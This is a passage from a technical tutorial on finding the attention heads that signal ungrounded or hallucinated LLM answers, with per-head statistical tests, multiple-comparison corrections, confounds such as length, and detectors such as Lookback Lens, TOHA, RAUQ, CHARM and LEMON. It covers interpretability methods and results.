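The coarsest label covers a whole response. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* counts a RAGTruth response as hallucinated if human annotators marked any part of it as hallucinated. A long summary with one wrong date therefore goes in the ungrounded group, and averaging attention over the whole summary can hide the error. Bazarova and colleagues found hallucinations harder to detect in long responses, which they attribute to the small share of hallucinated tokens.

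Span labels mark the wrong words in a response, so a wrong date, for example, can be compared with the correct words around it while the document, question and model stay constant. RAGTruth also labels whether each span contradicts the document or adds something to it, and whether the error is evident or subtle. Keeping these types separate is useful because a head that differs for contradictions may not differ for additions.

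People often disagree about where a span begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov examined 154 model outputs in which several people had independently marked the errors. In 22% of the 6,280 pairs of annotations that differed, one person's spans lay inside the other's. Each person's spans, compared with what most of the others had marked, scored an average of 0.65 on a measure of overlap and 0.29 on a measure that requires identical boundaries, where 1 is perfect agreement. Tokens at the edges of a span therefore have uncertain labels, and a researcher with enough data can leave them out.

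Token labels usually come from spans, but not every token in a span is an error. If a model splits "1978" into "19" and "78" and the correct year is 1987, "19" is right and the error begins at "78". Later tokens may only continue a mistake the model has already made. The first wrong token is therefore the best place to look for a cause, though the whole span is enough for detecting an error.

### Questions without a document

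Many studies of attention and hallucination use general-knowledge questions from TruthfulQA, NQ-Open or TriviaQA. Researchers normally ask these questions closed-book, without a source passage, so any "context attention" they measure is attention to the question and the instructions.

*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the lookback ratio to questions without documents by measuring attention to four parts of the text: the system prompt, the question, the marker that opens the response, and the tokens generated so far. For Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier trained on these ratios scored 0.69 on NQ-Open and 0.72 on TriviaQA in macro F1, which weights true and false answers equally. Attention to the prompt therefore gives some information about whether an answer is true. But low attention to the question might accompany a gap in the model's knowledge, and Jalilifard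 and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cannot distinguish such gaps from a failure to pass information between tokens.

Only the prompt shows whether a study measured grounding in a document, because studies can use the same dataset with or without its passages. SQuAD, for example, is a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Bazarova and colleagues used it to study answers based on a supplied text, but *The Illusion of Progress* used a version without the passages.

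### Comparing one head at a time

The simplest comparison subtracts one average from another:

difference = average context attention in grounded responses − average in ungrounded responses

A researcher can compute this for every head and plot the results as a map, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. A positive value means the head attends more to the context in grounded responses.

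Heads with large weights tend to stand out on the map. Suppose one head averages 0.60 in grounded responses and 0.55 in ungrounded ones, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in each group. Another averages 0.010 and 0.005, with a standard deviation of 0.002 in each group. The first head's difference is ten times larger, but it is only a quarter of the standard deviation within each group. If the values are roughly normally distributed, the AUROC is only about 0.57 for the first head and 0.96 for the second.

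The AUROC for a single head is the probability that it attends more to the context in a randomly chosen grounded response than in a randomly chosen ungrounded one. A value of 0.5 means the head doesn't distinguish the groups, and a value well below 0.5 means it attends more to the context when the response is ungrounded. AUROC depends only on how the responses rank by attention to the context, so a few extreme responses have little influence.

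The matching significance test is the Mann–Whitney test, a rank test. It pairs every grounded response with every ungrounded one and counts the pairs in which the grounded response has the higher value. With n grounded and m ungrounded responses, and U as this count:

AUROC = U / (n × m)

If the head has nothing to do with grounding, the AUROC still varies around 0.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of

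√((n + m + 1) / (12 × n × m))

The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this far from 0.5 by chance. It depends on the number of responses as well as the size of the difference, so a map of p-values alone can make tiny differences look important. With 3,610 answers split evenly between the groups, an AUROC of 0.52 is significant at the 5% level.

### Testing a thousand heads at once

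In an invented example, Llama-2-7B-chat has written 300 grounded and 100 ungrounded answers, each about a different document. A researcher measures each head's total attention to the document over one short span per answer. In ungrounded answers, this is the span where the text is wrong, and in grounded answers it is a random span of similar length. The researcher then runs a rank test on each of the 1,024 heads.

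At the 5% level, about 51 heads (0.05 × 1,024) would pass the test even if no head had anything to do with grounding. In the example, 140 pass. Some of them probably reflect a real difference, but we can't tell which from the test alone.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how uncorrected tests can mislead. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show regions responding to photographs of people. The paper reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights, which cannot have learned anything. With 300 sentences from film reviews as input, uncorrected tests still picked out many places in the network that seemed to track whether a review was positive.

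The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. A head in the example would then need a p-value below 0.00005, which corresponds to an AUROC above 0.64 or below 0.36. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it discards many heads with real, moderate differences.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most

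0.05 × k / 1,024

The first k heads pass. In the example, k is 31, which puts the cut-off at about 0.0015. On average, no more than 5% of the heads that pass this way are false positives, which here means at most one or two of the 31.

This guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or depend on each other only in certain ways. Heads in one model often behave alike, so false positives can cluster. To check for this, the researcher can shuffle the labels "grounded" and "ungrounded" among the answers and repeat all 1,024 tests. On average, about 51 heads will pass at the 5% level, but a single shuffle may produce far more. If shuffles often produce 140, the original result is weak evidence.

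### Length, position and token type

A head can pass every correction and still be unrelated to grounding. Agnimo and colleagues divided Llama-2-13B's RAGTruth responses into five groups by length. Annotators had found hallucinations in 27% of the shortest responses and 85% of the longest. Token count alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the 46 uncertainty measures on this model's responses. Context attention also changes with length, so many heads will differ between grounded and ungrounded responses because of length alone.

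One check is to compare only responses of similar length. Within the five length groups, the AUROC for token count fell close to chance, averaging 0.54 to 0.57. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) applied the same check to a detector and found AUROCs between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four of its length groups, so length could not explain the detector's success. The detector's AUROC was lower, at 0.865, for the longest tenth of the responses, but that figure is based on only 31 cases.

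Another check uses partial correlation, which removes the influence of a third variable. In *The First Token Knows* (2026), a confidence score correlated with answer length, possibly because wrong answers tend to be longer and less confident. Controlling for correctness shrank the correlation for Mistral from −0.13 to −0.03 on the question set PopQA, but only from −0.25 to −0.17 on TriviaQA, where the score still partly reflected length.

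Position and token type can also affect the comparison. Wrong spans often consist of names and numbers, while a random grounded span may contain mostly words like "the" and "of". A head that looks up names in the document will then differ between the groups even if it works equally well in both. In the invented example, the researcher therefore pairs each wrong span with a grounded span of the same type, at a similar position in an answer of similar length, and finds matches for 80 of the 100 wrong spans. When the tests are repeated on these pairs, again with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 12 of the 31 heads still pass and no others do.

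| Comparison (invented example) | Grounded and ungrounded answers | AUROC a head needs | Heads that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level, no correction | 300 and 100 | above 0.57 or below 0.43 | 140 |
| Corrected for 1,024 tests | 300 and 100 | above 0.61 or below 0.39 | 31 |
| Matched and corrected | 80 and 80 | above 0.66 or below 0.34 | 12 |

Some of the 19 heads may have been lost because of the smaller sample rather than confounds. Matching shrinks the sample, which raises the AUROC a head needs to pass from 0.61 to 0.66. A head with an AUROC of 0.63 would pass before matching and fail afterwards, even if its AUROC stayed the same. To separate the two effects, the researcher can draw 80 grounded and 80 ungrounded answers at random, without matching, and repeat the tests. If about 20 heads pass on average, the smaller sample accounts for about 11 of the lost heads and matching for about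 eight.

Matching can also remove part of a real effect. If a model writes longer answers because it has stopped using the document, comparing only answers of equal length will understate the difference. It therefore makes sense to report each head's AUROC before and after matching.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing results with those from a network of the same design with random weights. Here, the researcher would run the same 400 answers through a copy of Llama-2-7B-chat with random weights. This copy cannot retrieve information from the context, so if its heads also separate the two groups, the cause must be features of the text such as length or position.

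### Shared documents and held-out data

The example assumed a different document for each answer, but datasets often contain several. RAGTruth's question-answering part has 5,767 responses to 989 questions, or nearly six per question. Responses about the same document resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent responses. If each document has four answers with the same label, and a head's values for them correlate at 0.5, then 400 answers are worth about as much as 160 independent ones:

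400 / (1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5) = 160

A rank test that treats all 400 answers as independent will produce p-values that are too small. Resampling by document corrects for this. The researcher randomly draws as many documents as the original set contains, with replacement, and computes the AUROC using every answer about each document drawn. The researcher repeats this 1,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the AUROCs. If this range includes 0.5, the evidence that the head differs is weak.

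Heads also need to be tested on data not used to select them. Even if none of 1,024 heads could distinguish grounded from ungrounded answers, the best would reach an AUROC of about 0.61 by luck in a sample of 300 grounded and 100 ungrounded answers. A top-ranked head with a real difference probably also owes some of its rank to luck, so its AUROC tends to fall on new data. In the invented example, the researcher measures the 12 heads again on answers about new documents. All 12 still attend less to the document in ungrounded answers, but the AUROC of the strongest falls from 0.74 to 0.69, which is the figure to report.

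The new answers must not share documents with the old ones, or a head could seem to generalise when it only responds to the same texts. Agnimo and colleagues followed this rule by keeping all responses to a question on the same side of the split.

### A difference that reverses between models

Jalilifard and colleagues ran rank tests on the heads of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B. The models answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA and the 3,610 of NQ-Open, and GPT-4 labelled the answers. One of the statistics they tested was self-attention, the weight a token places on itself.

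In most heads of Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, self-attention was higher in hallucinated answers, especially in the later layers. In most heads of Llama and Mistral it was lower, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Jalilifard and colleagues interpret too much self-attention and too widely spread attention as two forms of the same problem, impaired sharing of context between tokens. That explanation is hard to test because it fits both higher and lower self-attention. The results show that a pattern found in one model family may be reversed in another. The cause of the reversal is unclear because Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B are also larger than the other two models.

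Jalilifard and colleagues averaged two other statistics over the heads of each layer, namely how much tokens attend to other tokens and the entropy of attention. Neither differed clearly between early and late layers, so the study does not support a general contrast between them.

The last layer did stand out on Forman–Ricci curvature, a measure from graph theory that is low where information has few alternative routes between tokens. In all four models, most heads of the last layer had lower curvature in hallucinated answers. In Llama and Mistral, the difference also extended across the other layers tested. But the study computed curvature only for the last five layers, so we can't tell from it how late layers compare with early ones.

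The curvature p-values are also not corrected for multiple comparisons. Qwen3-32B has 64 heads in each layer, so about 16 of the 320 heads in its last five layers would pass at the 5% level by chance. A majority of the heads in a layer is far more than chance would produce, but scattered significant heads elsewhere deserve little weight. The questions came without documents, so none of these results directly concerns grounding.

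### Heads that recur across datasets

Bazarova and colleagues studied answers based on supplied texts. Their method, TOHA, measures how closely a head ties the response to the prompt. It treats 1 minus the attention weight between two tokens as their distance, so strong attention means a short distance. It then links every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens, so that the total distance is as short as possible.

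Suppose a response has three tokens. "Opened" links to the prompt with a weight of 0.7, "in" links to "opened" with 0.8, and "1978" links to the prompt with 0.1. The distances are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9, which add up to 1.4. Dividing by the number of response tokens gives a score of 0.47. A higher score means the response has weaker ties to the prompt.

For each head, Bazarova and colleagues subtracted the average score of grounded responses from that of hallucinated ones, then compared the results across three datasets. The same four heads stood out on all three datasets in Mistral-7B, and the same three heads did in Llama-2-7B. This is much stronger evidence than a low p-value on one dataset. If the rankings were random, a head among the top four of 1,024 on one dataset would have about a 1 in 65,000 chance of being in the top four on both of the others. However, the agreement could still come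 from a confound that all three datasets share, such as wrong answers containing more names.

The same heads can also be much more useful on one task than on another. TOHA uses a small labelled set to select up to ten heads, then averages their scores on new responses. For Mistral-7B, its AUROC was 0.96 on SQuAD and 0.89 on conversational questions (CoQA), but only 0.60 on news summaries.

Which heads stand out also depends on the statistic. When Bazarova and colleagues ranked heads by entropy and two other measures, the best heads for MS MARCO, a set of questions, did not carry over to CoQA. Under the same selection procedure, the lookback ratio was weaker than TOHA's score. For Llama-2-7B, it reached 0.76 on CoQA, compared with 0.90 for TOHA's score, and 0.59 on one-sentence summaries, compared with 0.68. Researchers who claim that certain heads detect hallucinations therefore need to specify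 what they measured.

TOHA's score also counts the whole prompt, including the first token. In the selected heads, hallucinated responses often attended strongly to that token, which Bazarova and colleagues connect with text-copying heads that have nothing to copy. A strong link to the first token lowers the score just as a strong link to the document would, so this attention to the first token may hide part of the difference the score is meant to capture.

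### One head within a layer average

Averaging attention over a layer can hide a clear signal from one head. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) measured how much each head attends to the preceding token. They asked Llama-3.1 8B what the king is holding in a portrait of Henry VIII. The model's answer included a falcon, but the correct answer is gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 attended strongly to the preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where its attention dropped sharply. Most other heads in the layer paid little attention to the preceding token at any point.

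The pattern also appeared when Vazhentsev and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions. The two groups differed clearly in the head that attended most to preceding tokens. Averaging over all the heads in the layer largely hid the difference, since a drop of 0.16 in one of 32 heads lowers the layer's average by only 0.005 if the others stay the same.

Vazhentsev and colleagues found that selecting heads also improved an existing detector that adds up attention weights. Using one head per layer instead of all of them raised its average score over 12 datasets from 0.101 to 0.144, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.232 to 0.414 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, but fell from 0.117 to −0.043 on summaries of chat conversations.

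RAUQ selects the head in each layer that attends most to preceding tokens, without labels. In layer 13 of Llama-3.1 8B, it selected head 28 for every input in both a translation task and CoQA. In layer 14, it most often selected head 19 for translation (84% of cases) and head 16 for CoQA (only 27%). A stable choice shows that a head regularly attends to the preceding token, but not that its attention drops at errors in every task.

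RAUQ measures a head's attention to the preceding token, not to a document. When that attention drops, the weight moves to other tokens, which may include the document. But the problem with averages also applies to context attention. A curve of layer averages can be flat where one head changes a great deal, so the individual heads are worth plotting alongside it.

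## Training a detector on all heads and reading its weights

Comparing heads one at a time shows which of them behave differently in ungrounded responses, but not how well they detect errors together. Ten heads that are weak detectors on their own may work well together if each responds to a different kind of error. To measure how well the heads work together, researchers train a classifier on the measurements from all of them at once. The classifier gives every head a coefficient, but because of the way training works, a large coefficient is not reliable evidence that a head is responsible for grounding.

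### How the classifier arrives at its coefficients

The usual choice is logistic regression. Each training example is a span of text with a label, 1 if the context supports it and 0 if not, and a list of numbers, one per head. For Llama-2-7B-chat the list runs from x₁ to x₁₀₂₄. The classifier multiplies each number by that head's coefficient w, adds a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

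z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄x₁₀₂₄

P(grounded) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose a model had only two heads, with coefficients of 4 and −2, and b were −0.5. A span with lookback ratios of 0.30 and 0.20 would get z = 0.3 and a probability of 0.57. If the first ratio fell to 0.10, z would be −0.5 and the probability 0.38.

In the simplest form of training, b and all coefficients start at zero, so every span gets a probability of 0.5. The program then changes each head's coefficient in proportion to

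Σ (label − P) × x, over all training spans

and repeats this until the fit stops improving. A coefficient grows if the head's value is high on grounded spans that still have too low a probability. All heads work on the same remaining errors, so once one head has accounted for a span, less is left for the others. A head's coefficient therefore depends on which other heads the classifier can use.

With 1,024 coefficients, the classifier can also fit chance patterns in the training data. To limit this, researchers add a penalty for large coefficients. An L2 penalty grows with the sum of their squares and shrinks them all. An L1 penalty grows with the sum of their absolute values and sets many of them to exactly zero, which gives a sparse classifier.

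Both penalties depend on the scale of each head's ratio. A head whose ratio varies between 0.001 and 0.003 needs a coefficient 100 times larger than one whose ratio varies between 0.1 and 0.3 to have the same effect, and the penalties penalize that larger coefficient more. Dividing each head's values by their standard deviation before training removes this difference in scale.

### Lookback Lens

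Chuang and colleagues trained Lookback Lens in this way, with an L2 penalty, on the lookback ratios of all 1,024 heads. Llama-2-7B-chat wrote the 1,000 summaries and 2,655 answers they used. They decided against HaluEval, a dataset whose hallucinated responses GPT-3.5 wrote on request, because a classifier trained on it might learn to recognise the source of a text instead of its errors.

GPT-4o judged each response and listed the wrong phrases. People agreed with its judgement on 68 of 70 summaries and 47 of 50 answers. This agreement is better evidence for the overall judgements than for the exact boundaries of the wrong phrases, which also matter because the classifier trains on spans.

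Chuang and colleagues tested two ways of dividing the responses into examples. With marked spans, each wrong phrase was one ungrounded example. The text before the first wrong phrase, the text after the last one, and every response without errors were grounded examples. With sliding windows, every stretch of eight tokens was an example, and it counted as ungrounded if it overlapped a wrong phrase. The table gives the AUROC on test data from the training task and from the other task.

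| Trained on | Tested on | Marked spans | Eight-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 0.912 | 0.871 |
| Questions | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.661 |
| Summaries | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.853 |
| Summaries | Questions | 0.820 | 0.660 |

Marked spans are the easier test because GPT-4o has already found where the error begins and ends. They may also help the detector unintentionally, because a grounded span can be a whole response while an ungrounded one is often a few words, and the lookback ratio changes with position in the response. Equal-length windows remove some of that help. A detector running on new text has no marked spans, so 0.66 is the more realistic figure for a new task.

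The window results within one task are probably too high. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, and Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, point out that the original split could place parts of one response in both the training and the test data. They kept each response on one side of the split, scored single tokens instead of windows, and tuned the strength of the penalty. Lookback Lens then reached 0.719 on questions and 0.744 on summaries when trained on the same task, and 0.620 and 0.686 when trained on the other. Changing the task lowered the score by 0.06 to 0.10, compared with about 0.2 in the original window results. Much of the original drop may therefore come from test windows that were too similar to the training windows, although single tokens are also harder to score.

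A classifier on the model's hidden states (the residual stream at one layer) scored 0.836 and 0.847 on marked spans from the other task when it used layer 28, slightly worse than Lookback Lens on summaries and slightly better on questions. On windows, its scores fell to 0.577 and 0.588. An entailment model, which judges from the text alone whether the document supports the output, scored 0.766 and 0.586 on marked spans after training on about 731,000 examples.

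The detector also improved the model's output. Chuang and colleagues had the model generate eight candidate continuations of eight tokens each, kept the one with the best Lookback Lens score, and repeated this until the response was complete. The share of correct summaries on XSum, a second set of news articles, rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. This shows that the score is useful, but it does not show which heads caused the errors, because the procedure only selects among continuations and does not change the heads.

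### Which layers and heads the detector uses

To find which layers contain the information, Chuang and colleagues trained a separate detector on each block of four layers (128 heads per block). The AUROCs below are for marked spans from the task the detector was not trained on.

| Layers (of 32) | Questions to summaries | Summaries to questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.696 | 0.640 |
| 5–8 | 0.756 | 0.701 |
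| 9–12 | 0.754 | 0.683 |
| 13–16 | 0.812 | 0.782 |
| 17–20 | 0.808 | 0.782 |
| 21–24 | 0.644 | 0.731 |
| 25–28 | 0.660 | 0.744 |
| 29–32 | 0.664 | 0.714 |
| All | 0.853 | 0.820 |

Layers 13 to 20 did best in both directions, but no block did as well as the full set. The late layers did worse than layers 5 to 12 on summaries but better on questions. Because these are transfer results, a low score could mean that the heads in a block contain little information about grounding, or that they contain plenty but behave differently in the two tasks. Testing each block on new responses from its own training task would distinguish between these explanations. This matters because other studies disagree about the late layers.

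Chuang and colleagues also ranked heads by the absolute value of their coefficients and trained new detectors on only the top-ranked ones. The top ten heads gave an AUROC of 0.712 on summaries and 0.792 on questions. The top fifty gave 0.823 and 0.803. The top hundred gave 0.828 and 0.811, close to the results for all 1,024 heads.

A tenth of the heads is nearly enough, but the other nine tenths may still be informative. The 128 heads in layers 13 to 16, which were not selected by coefficient, came within 0.03 of the top hundred on both tasks. Comparing the top hundred with many random sets of a hundred heads would show how much the ranking contributes.

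### When removing the best heads changes nothing

A better way to test a ranking is to remove the top heads. Van Dijk (2026) did this with a sparse classifier in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*. The classifier's input was each head's divergence from uniform attention, computed over all the text so far, not just a document, and averaged over the answer's tokens.

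The models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B. In Llama, the difference between correct and incorrect answers was largest in the middle layers, and 53.5% of the heads the classifier selected were in the middle third of the model. Mistral was similar, with 46.3% in the middle third and 20.0% in the last. In Qwen, the middle and last thirds each had 35.9%, so the pattern doesn't hold for all three models.

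On TriviaQA, the Llama detector had an AUROC of 0.858. The AUROC was 0.857 without the five heads with the largest coefficients, 0.853 without the top ten, and 0.872 without the top fifty, so those fifty heads were not the only source of the signal. Removing a third of the layers also changed little. The AUROC was 0.849 without the early layers, 0.844 without the middle ones, and 0.862 without the late ones.

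These small differences are weak evidence. In the main results of van Dijk, the same model and dataset have an AUROC of 0.835, so two runs of the experiment differ by more than the removals change the score. The drop of 0.014 without the middle layers is therefore weak evidence that those layers matter most.

The stable result is that other heads can replace the top fifty. Two heads with identical values on every span show why, since the classifier's prediction depends only on the sum of their coefficients. If the best fit needs a sum of 2, an L2 penalty favours an even split, because 1² + 1² is 2 while 2² + 0² is 4. An L1 penalty is 2 in both cases, so it favours neither. Real heads are never exact copies. When two are nearly identical, a sparse classifier tends to give the whole coefficient to the one that fits the training data slightly better and zero to the other.

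A researcher who reads the sparse classifier's coefficients would conclude that one head matters and the other doesn't, although both heads contain the same information. With slightly different training data, the classifier could select the other head instead. If the researcher deletes the selected head and retrains, the classifier gives its coefficient to the other head and the AUROC stays the same.

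The L2 penalty used for Lookback Lens avoids this arbitrary choice, but it splits the weight among similar heads, so each one can rank too low. If the coefficients of ten identical heads sum to 2, each head gets 0.2. A weaker head that no other head resembles might get 0.5 and rank above all ten. A list of the top heads therefore favours heads with unusual information over heads in a large group of similar ones, even if any head in the group would be the better detector on its own.

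A coefficient thus shows how much a head adds to the classifier, given the other heads, not how much the language model relies on that head. Researchers test that reliance by masking the head while the model runs, since deleting it from the detector's input leaves the model's computation unchanged. Van Dijk similarly describes the classifier as a tool for extracting the signal, not an explanation of it.

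The selected heads also changed from one dataset to the next. Van Dijk repeated the selection with ten random seeds on four datasets. No head appeared on all four, and no combination of layer and head number appeared in all three models. The most consistently selected head was in Mistral's last layer. The classifier chose it on three datasets, in 10, 8 and 6 of the ten runs. For Llama, the paper lists twelve heads for HotpotQA, the only one of the four datasets with supporting text, and only one of those heads is also listed for TriviaQA. Correlated heads could explain part of this variation, because a sparse classifier may pick a different head from the same correlated group each time. But the tasks also differ, and a head that helps with a supplied text may not help with a closed-book question.

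Part of the signal had little to do with how the model wrote its answer. The detector still reached 0.767 on TriviaQA when it used only attention within the prompt, before the model had produced any tokens. Some questions are harder than others, and a classifier can learn to recognise them. Answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.36, which means longer answers were more often wrong. Reversing the score would give 0.64.

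Mi and colleagues select heads by measuring, for each head separately, how far the distribution of its lookback ratios differs between the two classes, rather than by using coefficients. They keep the heads with the largest differences, and their detector performed as well with this shorter list as with the full one. This method ranks identical heads equally, regardless of the other heads, but the list may fill up with near-copies and omit a weaker head that would have added something new.

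It helps to report both rankings, because a head's own AUROC measures how well it works alone, while its coefficient depends on the other heads in the detector. If a head has a high AUROC but a coefficient near zero, another head probably has nearly the same values. To check, a researcher can group heads whose values correlate strongly and retrain the detector without one group at a time. If the detector's AUROC falls only when the whole group is removed, the heads in that group share information that the remaining heads lack.

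### Heads with negative coefficients

In Lookback Lens, a positive coefficient means that more attention to the context makes a span more likely to be grounded, with the other heads held constant. Many heads had negative coefficients, and the detector did better with both kinds than with either alone. With only the hundred most positive heads, the AUROC was 0.754 on summaries and 0.744 on questions. With only the hundred most negative, it was 0.744 and 0.730. With the hundred heads whose coefficients were largest in absolute value, it was 0.828 and 0.811.

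Chuang and colleagues suggest that the positive heads ground the response in the context, while the negative heads keep it consistent with what the model has already written and so should attend to the generated text. While the model was generating the false phrase "and in Germany in the 14th century" in one answer, the ratio fell in the ten most positive heads and rose slightly in the ten most negative ones. If Chuang and colleagues are right, some heads could attend too much to the document, and summing context attention over all heads would cancel part of the signal.

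A head unrelated to grounding can also get a negative coefficient. Suppose head B has a ratio of 0.10 in short responses and 0.20 in long ones, whether they are grounded or not. Head A's ratio is always higher than B's, by 0.20 in grounded responses and by 0.10 in ungrounded ones. A short grounded response and a long ungrounded one then both give A a ratio of 0.30, so A alone can't distinguish them. Subtracting B's ratio from A's separates the groups perfectly. The classifier will therefore give B a negative coefficient to correct A for length, even though B's own AUROC is 0.5.

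The experiment with the most negative heads cannot rule this out, because retraining on those heads alone gives them new coefficients, some of which may be positive. Checking whether a head's own AUROC is well below 0.5 would be more informative.

### Detectors that use the whole attention map

The lookback ratio reduces a head's attention at each step to two averages. CHARM, a detector from Frasca and colleagues, uses the individual weights instead. It treats the text as a graph whose nodes are tokens. An edge connects two tokens if at least one head has a weight above 0.05 between them, and each edge carries the weights from all layers and heads. A neural network then updates each token's description using the tokens it attends to, and gives each response token a score. Frasca and colleagues prove that such a network can approximate the lookback ratio as closely as desired if it receives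 all the weights, including the small ones.

On the data from Lookback Lens, split by response, CHARM raised the AUROC from 0.719 to 0.748 on questions and from 0.744 to 0.754 on summaries. The graph network's gain on summaries is modest, less than half of what tuning the penalty had already added to Lookback Lens there (from 0.719 to 0.744). The links between tokens do contribute, since the AUROC on summaries fell from 0.754 to 0.708 when Frasca and colleagues removed them and kept only the information about individual tokens.

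Adding the hidden states from layer 24 to CHARM's input lowered its AUROC on both tasks with documents, to 0.722 and 0.709. On arithmetic problems, where the model had no document to follow, it raised the AUROC from 0.765 to 0.808. This fits the idea that attention is particularly informative about contextual errors, though the arithmetic test also used a different model and scored whole responses.

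CHARM did not solve transfer to new tasks. When trained on questions, it scored 0.641 on summaries, compared with 0.686 for Lookback Lens. When trained on summaries, it scored 0.655 on questions, compared with 0.620. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) tested other detectors on the six sources of HaluBench, a hallucination benchmark, using Qwen3-8B. A variant of Lookback Lens was mostly near chance on sources it had not trained on. Detectors that select heads or a layer using one source did not transfer to the others either, but RAUQ, which selects its heads without labels, did.

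A graph network has no single coefficient per head. Its layers mix the heads' attention weights in ways that depend on the input, so finding out which heads it uses requires further experiments, such as deleting heads from its input and retraining.

### Moving a detector to another model

A classifier with one coefficient per head does not work directly on a model with a different number of heads. To transfer their detector to Llama-2-13B-chat, which has 1,600 heads, Chuang and colleagues ran the same texts through it and the smaller model, then fitted a linear regression that predicts the smaller model's 1,024 ratios from the larger model's 1,600. The smaller model's detector could then use the predicted ratios. On marked spans from new questions, it reached 0.806, compared with 0.933 for a detector trained on the larger model. When the task also changed, it reached 0.735 on summaries and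 0.782 on questions, compared with 0.840 and 0.843.

These two models belong to the same family, and the method requires running both on the same text. Each predicted ratio also combines up to 1,600 heads, so a coefficient from the small model no longer corresponds to a particular head in the large one.

Even when two models have the same number of heads, as Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B do, heads at the same position don't correspond. Bar-Shalom and colleagues explain that swapping two heads in a layer, along with their parts of the output matrix, doesn't change what the layer computes. Nothing in training therefore ties a given job to head 13 rather than head 7. On the 104 wrong tokens that both models had written, the correlation between the two models' lookback ratios never exceeded 0.19.

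Their detector, LEMON, also works on a graph of tokens but ignores the numbering of heads. The better of its two versions applies the same small network to every head in every layer and averages the results at the end, so reordering the heads cannot change the score. It also uses the probability the model assigned to each token.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested LEMON on models it had not been trained on. Using the summaries, answers and business descriptions in RAGTruth, they trained it on five models and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. LEMON's average AUROC was 0.694. Lookback Lens scored 0.515 and CHARM 0.481, both no better than guessing. Matching each head to the head with the most similar average ratio in a reference model raised Lookback Lens's score only to 0.571. Token probabilities, which need no training, scored 0.598.

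Token probabilities also contributed to LEMON's advantage. Without them it scored 0.656, and a network that used the sequence of token probabilities but no attention scored 0.645. The most direct evidence that the numbering matters comes from a version of LEMON that mixed heads according to their position. It scored 0.587, even though it had the same input as the full version.

Label quality may have affected these figures. People labelled the responses of three of the models, and Qwen2.5-32B labelled those of the other three. An audit by Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that Qwen often marked supported statements as hallucinated, especially in answers and business descriptions. LEMON scored between 0.685 and 0.755 on the three models with human labels and between 0.648 and 0.663 on the others.

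Averaging over all heads lets LEMON transfer, but it also discards which head, in which layer, produced the signal, and that information is needed to locate a failure. Bar-Shalom and colleagues leave the use of LEMON to search for important heads to future work. They also ran it on answers from ten further models, where it averaged 0.677, compared with 0.538 for token probabilities. Those models answered from memory, with no document in the prompt, so LEMON was detecting factual errors rather than failures to use a context.

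## Telling context that was ignored from context that was read and lost

A detector can flag an answer as ungrounded without showing why the model departed from the document. Take the museum example again: the document gives 1987 as the opening year, but the model answers "1978", which it learned in training. Three different failures could produce this answer:

- Ignored: no head attends to "1987".
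- Lost: some heads attend to "1987", but the information doesn't survive to the last layers.
- Outweighed: the information survives, but the year from training gets a higher score.

This difference affects which repairs can work. Amplifying the heads that look up years may recover a year that the model read but lost before answering, but it can't help if those heads never attended to that year.

### What each failure should look like in the measurements

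If the model ignored the year, the attention weight on "1987" should be close to zero in every head when the model picks its answer. The question's tokens should also attend to it very little, because they could otherwise carry the year to the answer. If the year was lost or outweighed, at least a few heads should attend to it strongly in either case, so attention weights can't distinguish the two.

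To tell whether context was ignored or was read and then lost, a researcher has to look at the residual stream. The logit lens takes the vector after an intermediate layer and applies the model's last normalisation step and output matrix to it, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researcher can then follow the scores for "1987" and "1978" from layer to layer.

Raw scores are best to follow because probabilities add up to 1, so one token's probability can fall just because another token's score rises. Suppose that after layer 20 of 32, "1987" has a score of 12, "1978" has 10, and all other tokens are far behind. The probability of "1987" is then about 0.88. If later layers raise "1978" to 15, the probability of "1987" drops to about 0.05 because the training year has outweighed it, although its own score hasn't changed. If later layers instead lower "1987" to 7, its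 probability also drops to about 0.05, but because the model has lost the year. Subtracting the vocabulary average from each score makes layers easier to compare.

| Failure | Attention to "1987" | Score of "1987" in the logit lens | Final probability of "1987" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | near zero in all heads | low in every layer | low |
| Lost | high in some heads | never rises, or rises and then falls | low |
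| Outweighed | high in some heads | rises and stays up, but "1978" overtakes it | often second or third |

The logit lens detects only information that the output matrix can decode. If a middle layer represents the year in some other form, the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model has lost it. Before concluding that an answer in the model's memory outweighed the one in the document, the researcher needs to ask the question without the document to check that the model has a competing answer.

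### The two scores in ReDeEP

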